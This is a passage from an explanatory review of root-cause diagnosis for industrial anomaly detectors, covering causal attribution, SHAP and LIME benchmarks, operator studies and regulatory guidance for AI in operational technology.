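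outlier score = −log(probability of a reading at least this extreme)

Suppose a tank overflows only when a valve sticks and demand is low. These conditions are independent, with probabilities of 1 in 100 and 1 in 10, and the overflow has a probability of 1 in 1,000. Its score, the negative natural logarithm of that probability, is 6.9. The valve contributes 4.6 and the low demand 2.3, so the rarer condition gets twice the credit even though the overflow requires both.

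The method's results depend on a correct graph. If the engineer leaves out the arrow from inflow to volume, the model of the tank predicts a constant volume, so the constant reading looks normal. The analysis then fails to detect the missing 3 litres, and the method may wrongly identify the valve as the cause. Budhathoki and colleagues tested such omissions on 1,000 random graphs with one to five known faults upstream of the target. With the correct graph, the method ranked the faults better than a simple list of the most extreme readings. Its accuracy fell as they removed 10%, 20% and 40% of the arrows, but not below that of the simple list.

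This is fairly encouraging for an engineer with an incomplete plant diagram. But the researchers did not test added or reversed arrows, and both the true and the fitted equations were linear. They warn that they would have no reason to expect sensible results if the form of the equations were completely wrong.

Budhathoki and colleagues also applied the method to four extreme flows in an English river in March 2019. The measuring station lies just below where three rivers meet, and the graph has an arrow from each river to the station. The method attributed the peak on 16 March almost entirely to the flows upstream, which is sensible but close to what the water balance already implies. The weather could explain why all three rivers were high, but it appears in the graph only as an unmeasured common cause, so the method cannot attribute the peak to it. They state that they assume the root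 causes are among the variables.

Later work addresses several of these restrictions. *Root Cause Explanation of Outliers under Noisy Mechanisms* (2023) also allows the strength of a link to change, as it might when deposits in a heat exchanger weaken the cooling water's effect on temperature. Okati, Garrido Mejia and colleagues (2024) point out in *Root Cause Analysis of Outliers with Missing Structural Knowledge* that anomalies are rare by definition, so the counterfactual method has to use its equations where there is little data. In the conference version of that paper, Orchard, Okati and colleagues (2025) add that an investigator often has only one or a few abnormal observations, while most methods need more.

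### Loops and faults that hide each other

Control loops are a more basic difficulty, because the level affects the inflow and the inflow affects the level. An engineer can remove the loop from the graph by treating each minute's readings as separate variables, but this makes the graph much larger. The method in *Root Cause Analysis of Outliers in Unknown Cyclic Graphs* (Schkoda and Janzing, 2025) allows loops and works without knowing the graph, as long as all the relations are linear. It multiplies the abnormal readings by the inverse of the covariance matrix calculated from normal data. If the fault is strong enough, only the root cause and its direct causes stand out in the result. The method then discards any variable whose own reading is normal.

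Without loops, this leaves a single root cause if there was only one fault. With loops, it leaves a shortlist containing the root cause and any of its direct causes on the same loop. For the leaking tank, the shortlist would ideally contain the level and the inflow. But better control makes the fault harder to locate from deviations alone, because a good controller keeps the level so close to normal that the last step could discard it, leaving only the inflow.

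The method also assumes that the fault spreads through the same relations as normal variation. This assumption fails if the leak grows until the inlet valve is fully open and can no longer respond. When the cause is unmeasured, the method can at best find the first measured variables that the cause affects.

Simultaneous faults can hide each other. If a pump delivers 3 litres a minute too much and the pipe after it leaks 3 litres a minute, a meter downstream reads normal. Schkoda and Janzing give an equivalent example, in which their method cannot identify the second fault because its effect exactly cancels that of the first. They treat exact cancellation as a rare coincidence. Near-cancellation is less of a coincidence in a plant, because controllers are designed to cancel disturbances.

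### Comparisons on industrial data

On data from real plants, methods described as causal do not always locate faults better than attributions do. *Conditional Attribution for Root Cause Analysis in Time-Series Anomaly Detection* compared both kinds on the SWaT water treatment data. Of the three causal methods in the table, RCD and CIRCA were designed for faults in online services, while AERCA learns which variables help to predict one another over time. The figures are the average share of attacked devices that appear in the top three or top ten of each ranking.

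| Method | First three | First ten |
|---|---|---|
| Random order (expected) | 0.059 | 0.196 |
| Kernel SHAP | 0.055 | 0.138 |
| RCD | 0.000 | 0.300 |
| CIRCA | 0.000 | 0.300 |
| AERCA | 0.290 | 0.455 |
| ShaTS | 0.393 | 0.601 |
| Conditional attribution | 0.537 | 0.694 |

Kernel SHAP ranked the attacked devices no better than a random order. For all five detectors in the study, its top three included only 4.1% to 9.7% of the attacked devices. One possible reason is the large number of inputs in a window of 50 time steps. ShaTS, which groups these inputs, did far better and also beat the causal methods.

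Other results for SHAP on the same plant are better. Avdalović and colleagues averaged the attributions over the 50 time steps after each alarm. SHAP ranked the attacked device in its top five 21% of the time, compared with about 10% for a random order. LIME did so 10% of the time and never ranked the right device first. SHAP's poor results in the 2026 comparison may therefore be partly due to how the researchers ran it, but neither study gives an operator much reason to trust SHAP's first choice on SWaT.

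Conditional attribution replaces one device's history with values from the three normal periods in which the other devices behaved most similarly, then measures how far the anomaly score falls. This avoids many impossible combinations, but it is still an intervention on the detector's input. In the leaking tank, the other readings are normal, so the method would substitute an inflow of 10 from normal periods, the score would fall, and the inflow would rank first. The method's good results on SWaT are consistent with this, because the attackers there manipulated devices that the plant records, so the true cause, unlike a leak, is always among the devices being ranked.

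The same paper includes a case study of a working blast furnace with more than 100 sensors. The researchers tested the explanations against historical anomalies annotated by experts and artificial anomalies inserted into the readings. They report that the method consistently identified the right sensors. The artificial anomalies test only part of what an operator needs, because changing recorded data does not make the furnace or its controllers react. The historical cases are better evidence, although they depend on the experts' judgement of what went wrong.

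Some studies combine SHAP with causal discovery, which tries to infer a graph of causes from data. In their Tennessee Eastman study, dos Santos and colleagues used SHAP to select 10 of the 52 variables, then used five causal discovery algorithms to draw graphs of those ten. SHAP was useful for choosing inputs, since a neural network using only those ten variables was as accurate as one using all 52 (87.2%), and its balanced accuracy, which gives normal and faulty data equal weight, rose from 65% to 71%.

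The causal conclusion has much less support. The two cooling-water flows were central in all five graphs, which the researchers took as confirmation that SHAP had found causally important variables. But the algorithms could only choose among variables that SHAP had already selected. Leaving out the other 42 can also create false links, since two variables may be related only through one that is missing. At least one of the algorithms, PC, assumes that no such variable is missing. The graphs also contain no loops, although the cooling-water flows belong to control loops. A flow can be central to such a graph because the controller uses it to respond to many different faults.

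### Treating abnormal readings as symptoms

Consistency-based diagnosis starts from a description of how a plant behaves when everything works, and looks for components that cannot all be working. For the tank, the description is the water balance. If the tank is sound and all three instruments are correct, an inflow of 13, an outflow of 10 and a constant level contradict that balance. The tank and the three instruments form a conflict, so at least one of them must be faulty. A diagnosis is a set of components that, if assumed faulty, would remove every contradiction. It is minimal if no component can be left out.

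The conflict gives four minimal diagnoses: a fault in the tank, the inflow meter, the outflow meter or the level sensor. These are the four explanations of the tank's readings considered earlier. They include the leak, although nothing measures it, but exclude the inlet valve because the water balance holds at any valve position. If a second inflow meter also reads 13, there is a second conflict, with the new meter in place of the old one. Both inflow meters must now be faulty to explain the readings, while a fault in any one of the other three components is still enough to explain them.

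Most plants have no complete description of this kind, so Ozgunay, Travé-Massuyès and colleagues (2026) learn one from data in *An Explainable GNN Framework for Component-Level Anomaly Diagnosis*. A GNN, or graph neural network, makes predictions by passing information along the links of a graph. Their method learns these links from normal operation, connecting one sensor to another if the first sensor's past readings help predict the second's. The network then forecasts every sensor's readings, and the method treats the sensors with the most abnormal readings as the symptoms.

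This method treats the links as components, rather than the devices. From each symptom, it traces the links backwards through other symptoms until it reaches a normal sensor, and the links on these paths form a conflict. A standard solver then finds the smallest sets that contain at least one link from every conflict. To rank these sets, the researchers retrain part of the network on data from the fault and check which links change most in weight.

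Their clearest success came with a sticking valve in the reactor cooling water of the Tennessee Eastman process. The symptoms were the reactor temperature, the cooling-water flow and the temperature of the water leaving the reactor. The top diagnosis was a single link, from the cooling-water flow to the reactor temperature, whose weight changed by 0.34. The next best diagnosis scored 0.15. For an attack on SWaT that held valve MV303 closed for 12 minutes, the link that changed most joined a pump and a pressure sensor in the correct stage of the plant, but none of the top three diagnoses included the valve.

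These cases show that the method can find the right area, but not how often. Ozgunay and colleagues discuss three diagnoses, give no success rate across the 20 simulated faults, and do not compare their diagnoses with SHAP or LIME. They do report detection results for every fault, with an average F1 score of 0.70 against 0.62 for the best of three other graph-based detectors. The score was only 0.35 on the fault with warm condenser water, for which the control system compensates. Unreliable detection leaves the method with few symptoms on which to base a diagnosis.

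Two assumptions also limit where an operator could use the method. It assumes all sensors are healthy, which excludes stuck sensors and many of the attacks on SWaT, though Ozgunay and colleagues plan to relax this. It also needs the fault to be strong and persistent enough to supply data for retraining, so the full diagnosis comes some time after the first alarm. The learned links are also uncertain evidence of a cause because they show what helps prediction. In the detector that Ammar Khodja and colleagues built, the strongest learned links did not match the plant's known connections.

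### From an attribution to a cause

An attribution can be evidence about where to look for a fault. If a fault elsewhere in the plant would have produced a different attribution, a high attribution for the tank's inflow makes a problem near the tank more likely. But the attribution would be the same under all four explanations of the tank's readings, so it cannot help an operator choose between them. The operator needs observations that would differ depending on which explanation is true.

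| Possible cause | Recent history | Portable meters on inlet and outlet | Both valves closed for ten minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leak | Level dips, then inflow settles at 13 | 13 and 10 | Tank loses 30 litres |
| Inflow meter reads high | Inflow reading rises but valve does not move | 10 and 10 | No change |
| Outflow meter stuck | Level dips, then inflow settles at 13 | 13 and 13 | No change |
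| Level sensor stuck | Level reading is flat while inflow keeps rising | 13 or more, and 10 | No change |

Timing is the easiest of these observations to check, since many plants already store their readings. A dip in the level before the inflow rises suggests that the controller was responding to a loss of water. The order of events is not proof, because instruments respond at different speeds and a slow sensor can make a cause appear to follow its effect. Interpreting the order requires knowledge of the process, which also supplies the water balance that shows 3 litres a minute are missing.

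The portable meters give a physical check that does not depend on the plant's own instruments. This matters most if an attacker may have falsified both the current readings and the stored history.

Closing both valves is a controlled intervention on the plant. It gives the most direct evidence of a leak, provided that the valves shut tightly and someone measures the level independently. It also cuts off the customers for ten minutes, and a similar test in a chemical reactor could be dangerous. An engineer can try the test in a simulator first, but a simulator can show only effects that its equations include. For the tank, the history and the portable meters together distinguish all four causes without interrupting the supply, so the operator can save the shutdown test for cases where the two conflict.

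## What operators do with explanations and what official guidance asks for

Telling a leak from a stuck sensor takes trend records, independent measurements and someone who knows the process, so an attribution can help only as part of an investigation that people carry out. There is still little research on those people. Industrial practitioners have told researchers what kind of explanation they would like, and a few studies have followed security analysts at work. None of these studies had plant operators diagnose staged faults with and without SHAP or LIME, which would be the most useful test.

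### What practitioners say they need

For *Adopting AI to Protect Industrial Control Systems*, Fung, Zeng and Bauer (2025) interviewed 18 practitioners who protect such systems, where AI-based detectors are still uncommon. The practitioners often struggled with tasks beyond detection, such as diagnosing an alarm, and the paper recommends designing AI tools for those tasks. This suggests that a detector without an explanation leaves much of the job undone, though it does not show that diagnosis is harder than detection.

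*Detecting, Explaining, and Managing Anomalies in Industrial Control Systems (ICS)* (Fung, Zeng and Bauer, 2024) reports on interviews with participants who included engineers, vendors and consultants. The interviewees' work with alarms has three phases: setting up detection before an incident, diagnosing and responding during it, and improving the alarm rules afterwards. Barriers to adopting AI included limited data collection, regulatory requirements and low trust in vendors' technology. The researchers suggest interactive pilot projects, in which practitioners can see how a model works before they rely on it.

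Alongside their 2024 experiment on attributions, Fung and colleagues surveyed seven people who work with industrial control systems, including security engineers, a consultant and a supervisor of operators for unmanned vehicles. All seven had used rule-based anomaly detection, and four reported using machine learning. Some complained that false alarms sent them on "wild goose chases", and others said that alerts came with too little context to trace a cause. They expected attributions to help them choose which tests to run or which written procedure to consult.

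The researchers showed them a sample ranking for an attack on SWaT, the water treatment testbed, and asked how useful such a list would be during an attack. They varied the length of the list and how often it would omit the attacked device. The table gives the average ratings, from 1 (not at all useful) to 5 (extremely useful), with the omission rate in brackets.

| Devices listed | High omission rate | Medium omission rate | Low omission rate |
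|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.29 (70%) | 2.00 (40%) | 2.86 (20%) |
| 5 | 1.57 (50%) | 2.57 (30%) | 4.14 (10%) |
| 10 | 1.57 (40%) | 2.86 (20%) | 4.29 (5%) |
| 20 | 2.14 (30%) | 3.14 (10%) | 4.43 (5%) |

A list of all 34 devices in that version of the data always includes the right one, but it scored only 2.43. Fung and colleagues conclude that practitioners prefer to see the top 10 to 20 devices.

The ratings suggest that accuracy mattered more than length. Five pairs of lists in the table have the same omission rate but different lengths, and the shorter list scored at least as well in four of them. At an omission rate of 10%, for example, a list of five devices scored 4.14 and a list of 20 scored 3.14. In the fifth pair, at 5%, the list of 20 scored 0.14 higher than the list of ten, a difference equal to one participant rating it one point higher. Longer lists did well mainly because they left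 out the attacked device less often.

Twenty devices picked at random from 34 would omit the attacked one 41% of the time, so a top-20 ranking that omits it 30% of the time is only a little better than chance.

The "high" omission rates roughly match those from one neural network's raw errors on SWaT, and the "medium" rates match those from the team's best combination of methods for that network. The lists rated above 4 were therefore more accurate than those the best combination produced. Participants also rated hypothetical lists rather than diagnosing anything, so the survey measures how useful they expected an attribution to be.

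### A dashboard at the Boxberg power plant

In *XAI for Anomaly Analysis by Power Plant Operators*, Dix, Koltermann and colleagues worked with people who run the coal-fired power station at Boxberg, Germany, and built a dashboard for a 900-megawatt unit there using ten years of control-system records. An autoencoder detects the anomalies. For each one, the dashboard shows similar past anomalies, related alarms, a ring chart of each signal's contribution, and a plot of each signal's actual and expected values over time.

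In September 2023 the team presented the dashboard during a training day and then interviewed five operators for about 15 minutes each. Their experience ranged from a few months to 40 years. All five gave the chart of signal contributions the highest rating, because it would help the control room decide where to send a field operator. Most also rated the comparison of actual and expected values "absolutely helpful". Their current screens do not show the limits for a signal, so operators have to look them up elsewhere in the control system.

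The chart adds up each signal's reconstruction error over the period of the anomaly and does not use SHAP or LIME. The "expected" line is the autoencoder's reconstruction. Both can mislead when one broken sensor distorts the reconstruction of a healthy one, as in the earlier two-sensor example. The dashboard would then show the healthy sensor far from its expected value and could attribute most of the anomaly to it.

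An operator could find that display clear and helpful and still send a colleague to the wrong sensor. The interviews could not reveal this mistake, because the operators rated the parts of the dashboard without having to find a fault. The dashboard's developers also ran the evaluation, which may have made the operators more polite. The study is good evidence that operators want help narrowing down where a problem is, but it does not show that this chart gives them the right location.

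The operators agreed that AI may alert them but should never intervene by itself, and that they should judge whether an anomaly is real before anyone acts. One field operator pointed out that a person standing beside an engine can hear a strange noise that nobody in the control room would notice. Operators also found it useful to see similar past anomalies if someone had already investigated them, because the repair log might then suggest a solution.

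Attribution values that satisfy a researcher may not help an operator. In *Explaining Process Control Optimisation Recommendations via GradientSHAP and Implicit Differentiation* (2026), which covers advice on control settings rather than alarms, process experts skipped the detailed attributions and looked for the final recommendation. A reviewer with no background in SHAP found the section on SHAP values unclear. The researchers removed the raw values, put a one-sentence recommendation first and rounded the remaining figures. These changes make the text easier to use, but for an alarm, a single recommendation could hide that two devices had almost equal scores.

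### Whether explanations improve decisions

The closest thing to a field test of SHAP comes from computer security. *Explainable AI in Cybersecurity Operations* (Nyre-Yu, Morris and colleagues, 2022) reports on a pilot with 11 analysts who investigate suspicious files at a large company. A classifier already labelled each file as malicious, benign or uncertain. The researchers added a TreeSHAP chart of the ten features that most influenced the label and recorded whether the analysts opened it.

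Data collection ran for 36 days before the change and 43 days after it. The classifier triggered 2,834 alerts, and analysts promoted 17 of them to events for deeper investigation. The analysts opened the older explanation tool for two of the nine events before the change, and the SHAP chart for two of the eight events after it.

Part of the reason was practical, since the chart was in a collapsible menu in a separate program and some analysts had missed the training session. But the researchers also concluded that they had misunderstood the analysts' job. The analysts had to decide whether a file was dangerous, and they had other evidence, including the file itself. Working out why one of several detection tools had flagged it was not necessarily the quickest way to decide.

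Nyre-Yu and colleagues report that the chart did not make decisions more accurate, but their pilot was unlikely to detect an improvement. They recorded analysts' agreement with the classifier rather than their accuracy, and the analysts agreed in 15 of the 16 events with a definite label. Analysts opened the new chart in only two events, so the comparison provides almost no evidence of its effect on those who used it. The finding that analysts rarely used the chart is better supported. Only one of the 11 analysts completed the questionnaire on trust, so the pilot could not measure trust either.

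The three people who maintained the classifier had more reason to ask how it worked, because they looked for wrong predictions and decided which examples to add to the training data. They wanted to see the classifier's confidence, the total evidence for each label and the top ten features. This fits the case reports in which SHAP was most convincing as a tool for debugging a detector. A plant might do well to give attributions to the engineers who maintain its detector before showing them to operators.

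Counting correct decisions can also hide poor diagnosis. Moosmann, Pekaric and Apruzzese (2026), in *Can SOC Operators Explain their Decisions while Triaging Alarms?*, studied 12 analysts at a security operations centre (SOC) that monitors computer systems and industrial controllers for attacks. Each analyst had 30 minutes to judge six real cases from the centre's records and explain each decision in writing. They saw no AI explanations and could not use AI.

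Analysts got 60 of the 72 decisions (83%) right, but correctly explained only 22 of those 60. In a case where a developer's ordinary activity had set off alerts, 11 analysts recognised the false alarm, but only one explained it correctly. Four of the six cases were false alarms, so someone who dismissed every case would have scored 67% without understanding any of them.

Many analysts said that information was missing, although nearly all of it was in the logs or the company's equipment database. They struggled to find and combine it under time pressure, and another ranked list might not help with that. The result comes from one centre and a short exercise, but it is a good reason to ask operators in any plant test of SHAP what they think is wrong, as well as whether the alarm is real.

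### When the explanation is wrong

An operator who trusts a wrong explanation may do worse than one who has no explanation. Before the pilot, some of the same researchers ran a study with people who were not security analysts. Nyre-Yu and colleagues report that these participants often agreed with the AI's verdict whatever the explanation showed, and that the number of features displayed made no significant difference. If people accept a verdict regardless of the explanation, the explanation can't help them catch the detector's mistakes.

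Whether SHAP is worth using may depend on how much harm a wrong explanation does. Suppose operators find the faulty device in time in 50% of incidents without an explanation, in 80% with a ranking that puts the faulty device first, and in 20% with a ranking that puts a healthy device first. The rankings would help only if they put the faulty device first more than half the time. In the 2024 experiment, the best first-place rate for raw errors was 39%. At that rate, operators would find the faulty device in time in only 43% of incidents.

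If operators were less easily misled and still succeeded in 45% of incidents after a wrong ranking, the same rankings would raise their overall success rate to 59%. Researchers have measured how often rankings are wrong, but they also need to measure how operators respond to the wrong ones. *Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage* (2026) reports that there is little evidence on how such signals affect analysts' decisions, particularly where one kind of mistake is much more serious than the other. This imbalance is normal in a plant, where an unnecessary inspection is usually far less serious than a chemical overflow.

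Plants could adapt trial designs from security research. *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent* (2025) randomly assigned 167 security analysts to three groups, each of which sorted a queue of 25 emails. One group received the emails in random order. A second received them in an order set by an AI agent but did not know that AI was involved. The third received the same order along with the agent's verdicts and reasons. This comparison separates the benefit of a better order from the effect of everything else the agent provides, but it cannot separate the effect of the verdicts from that of the reasons, because the third group saw both. A trial of SHAP would need a further group that saw the alarm without the attributions.

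*Human-Centered Explainability in AI-Enhanced UI Security Interfaces* (2026) tested four styles of explanation on the same participants and recorded how often they changed their first judgement after reading one. A plant trial could count these changes separately for right and wrong first judgements, because an explanation that corrects 10 mistakes but causes 12 new ones changes many judgements and still leaves operators with more errors overall.

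Other ways of presenting evidence leave more of the thinking to the operator. *ContextBuddy* (2025) notes that recommendations with explanations can speed up decisions but may lead people to rely on AI too much. Delaying the recommendation can counter this, but may make experienced analysts rely on it too little. Its user study therefore shows participants evidence for and against each type of intrusion without recommending one.

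For the leaking tank in the earlier example, such a display could list each possible cause with the observations that fit or contradict it. SHAP alone could not produce this list, because its attribution was the same for every cause.

*It is Not Yet Another Tool* (2026) describes an AI tool built into analysts' existing work at another security centre. The tool gathers evidence from several systems and drafts a report, but the analyst makes the final decision. Two researchers who worked in the centre first used it on their own cases, and gave it to experienced analysts only once they were comfortable relying on its output to close cases. Analysts could choose whether to use it, and the researchers briefed them on its limits. A similar tool in a plant could fetch the trends, maintenance records and drawings for the devices at the top of a ranking, which would help operators discover a wrong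 ranking sooner.

### Turning a ranking into a story

Language models can turn a list of device codes into readable text. In a master's dissertation, *AXIS*, Dutta (2025) built a system that does this for SWaT. An autoencoder raises the alarm, and the system ranks the devices using the combination of methods that did best in the 2024 experiment. It then looks up the top device in a collection of 230 documents on the plant's equipment and known attack methods. A language model receives the results, along with statistics on how the device's readings changed, and writes a summary of the anomaly, its possible causes, its consequences and what to do about it.

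This adds information that SHAP and LIME don't provide, such as what a device does and which equipment depends on it. Six people with little or no experience of industrial control rated three kinds of explanation. Their average confidence that they understood the problem was 3.00 out of 5 with the ranking and a plant diagram, and 4.50 when they also had the text from the full version of AXIS. Their reported mental effort fell from 3.50 to 2.33.

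Dutta tested the text under favourable conditions, using eight attacks for which the ranking had correctly identified the manipulated component. The three cases in the user study came from those eight. All six participants gave the full version the highest score for trustworthiness, but in a separate check of the eight texts, its descriptions of the physical consequences averaged only 1.25 out of 2 for accuracy. People without plant experience would have had trouble noticing the inaccuracies.

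Dutta also tested what happens when the ranking is wrong. In one attack, two chemical sensors, AIT-402 and AIT-502, were manipulated to cause overdosing, but the ranking put AIT-201, a conductivity sensor, first. The language model then described "a minor disturbance affecting the conductivity measurement" and warned that it could lead to incorrect control actions. The conductivity reading had changed by 0.01%, while those of the manipulated sensors had risen by 80% and 87%.

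Retrieving documents did not prevent the mistake, because the documents were about the wrong sensor. Accurate details of AIT-201 and its connections probably made the mistaken explanation more convincing. The raw ranking would at least have let an operator see the two other sensors just below AIT-201. Dutta used a small language model. A stronger one might have flagged such a tiny change as doubtful, but it still could not have described readings it did not receive.

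When Dutta supplied the top three devices instead of one, the text correctly treated the two chemical sensors as the main problem. This is a sensible improvement, but it worked here because both manipulated sensors were in the top three and the statistics showed two very large changes, which a simple table of readings would also have shown. The model would have much less useful information in a subtler attack, or in one where the manipulated device ranked tenth.

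The prompt is also risky because it ties root causes to a catalogue of attack techniques. This suits a set of recorded attacks, but with a worn sensor it would push the model towards describing an attack that never happened. A safer summary would list several candidate devices with their readings, include ordinary faults among the possible causes, and include a check that would distinguish between those causes.

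### What the security agencies advise

The joint guidance by CISA and ASD's ACSC and partner agencies in six countries gives owners of critical infrastructure non-binding advice on AI in operational technology (OT), the computers and devices that control physical processes. The agencies recommend that operators ask for AI outputs with clear documentation of how the system reached them, and that owners explore interpretable models or explanation tools where possible. But they note that such tools are designed to help AI developers, and call it "an open question" whether the techniques would be adequate for OT.

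That caution fits the security pilot, where explanations were more useful to the people who maintained the classifier than to the analysts. It also means that an owner who adds SHAP to a detector has followed one of the recommendations but has not established whether the alarms are safe to act on.

Much of the agencies' other advice concerns checks that do not depend on the explanation. They want staff to learn to validate AI output with other evidence, such as a different sensor, a voltage reading or their own senses. They warn that people who rely heavily on AI may lose the skills they need when it fails, and may miss safety information that the AI missed. In the earlier example, checking the flow sensor against a portable meter would show that it was stuck, which SHAP could not do.

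The agencies also ask owners to compare the number of false alarms with the number of real ones. Suppose a plant has one false alarm a day and one real incident a year. Only one alarm in 366 is real, but SHAP produces a ranking for all of them. Almost all the explanations operators read would be for false alarms, and they might stop reading them before the real incident. The agencies list this kind of distraction as a separate risk because alarm errors add to operators' mental load and can lead to further mistakes.

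According to the guidance, language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions for OT environments". A tool like AXIS can stay within that advice if it only drafts an explanation and an operator decides what to do. It is less clear whether the tool does so when its text recommends an action and the operator has no time to check it.

The agencies recommend logging the AI system's inputs, outputs and times so that people can audit its behaviour. For SHAP, a useful record would also include the detector version, the background data and the random seed, since changing any of these can alter the ranking. Without them, an investigator could not reproduce the ranking an operator saw during an incident. The agencies add that current international AI standards mostly address ordinary computing, and that AI systems may not meet the strict safety standards of critical infrastructure.

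### European law and aviation

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, creates binding duties, and its list of high-risk uses includes AI systems intended as safety components in running critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, and the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. The preamble gives systems that monitor water pressure as an example, but excludes components intended solely for cybersecurity. A detector that protects a water network from dangerous pressures could therefore be high-risk, while one used only to catch intruders may not be, even if both use the same model and readings.

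Article 13 requires high-risk systems to be transparent enough for the organisations that use them to interpret the output and use it appropriately. Article 14 requires a design that lets people oversee the system, interpret its output correctly and override it. It also mentions automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. A ranking of sensors might help a supplier comply with Article 13, but it could work against Article 14 if operators followed it without checking.

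Article 86 of the Act also gives people a right to an explanation of certain decisions that significantly affect them, but it excludes the critical-infrastructure systems on the high-risk list. Even without that exclusion, the right would belong to the person affected by a decision, such as someone refused a loan, and not to the operator who has to interpret an alarm. An operator's claim to usable information rests on Articles 13 and 14.

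Under the original Act, these duties for high-risk systems would apply from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them to 2 December 2027 at the latest for systems on this list, so a plant owner should check the current law before planning around either date.

Aviation guidance is more specific about who an explanation is for. In its 2024 concept paper on machine learning, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency defines explainability as giving people understandable, reliable and relevant information on how an application produces its results, with suitable detail and timing. It separates the explanations that users need during operation from those that engineers and investigators need during development or after an incident. A SHAP chart of 690 inputs that takes 40 seconds to compute might help an investigator but be useless to a controller who has to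 act within ten seconds.

None of these texts treats a SHAP or LIME ranking as sufficient evidence that a system is safe. The AI Act names neither method, and the security agencies leave open whether explanation techniques are good enough for industrial control. Under the aviation agency's definition, a supplier would have to show that an explanation is reliable and relevant to its user, and a plausible chart alone does not show this. A supplier could include SHAP results in a safety case as evidence of what the detector responds to, alongside tests with staged faults and trials in which operators sometimes receive a wrong ranking.
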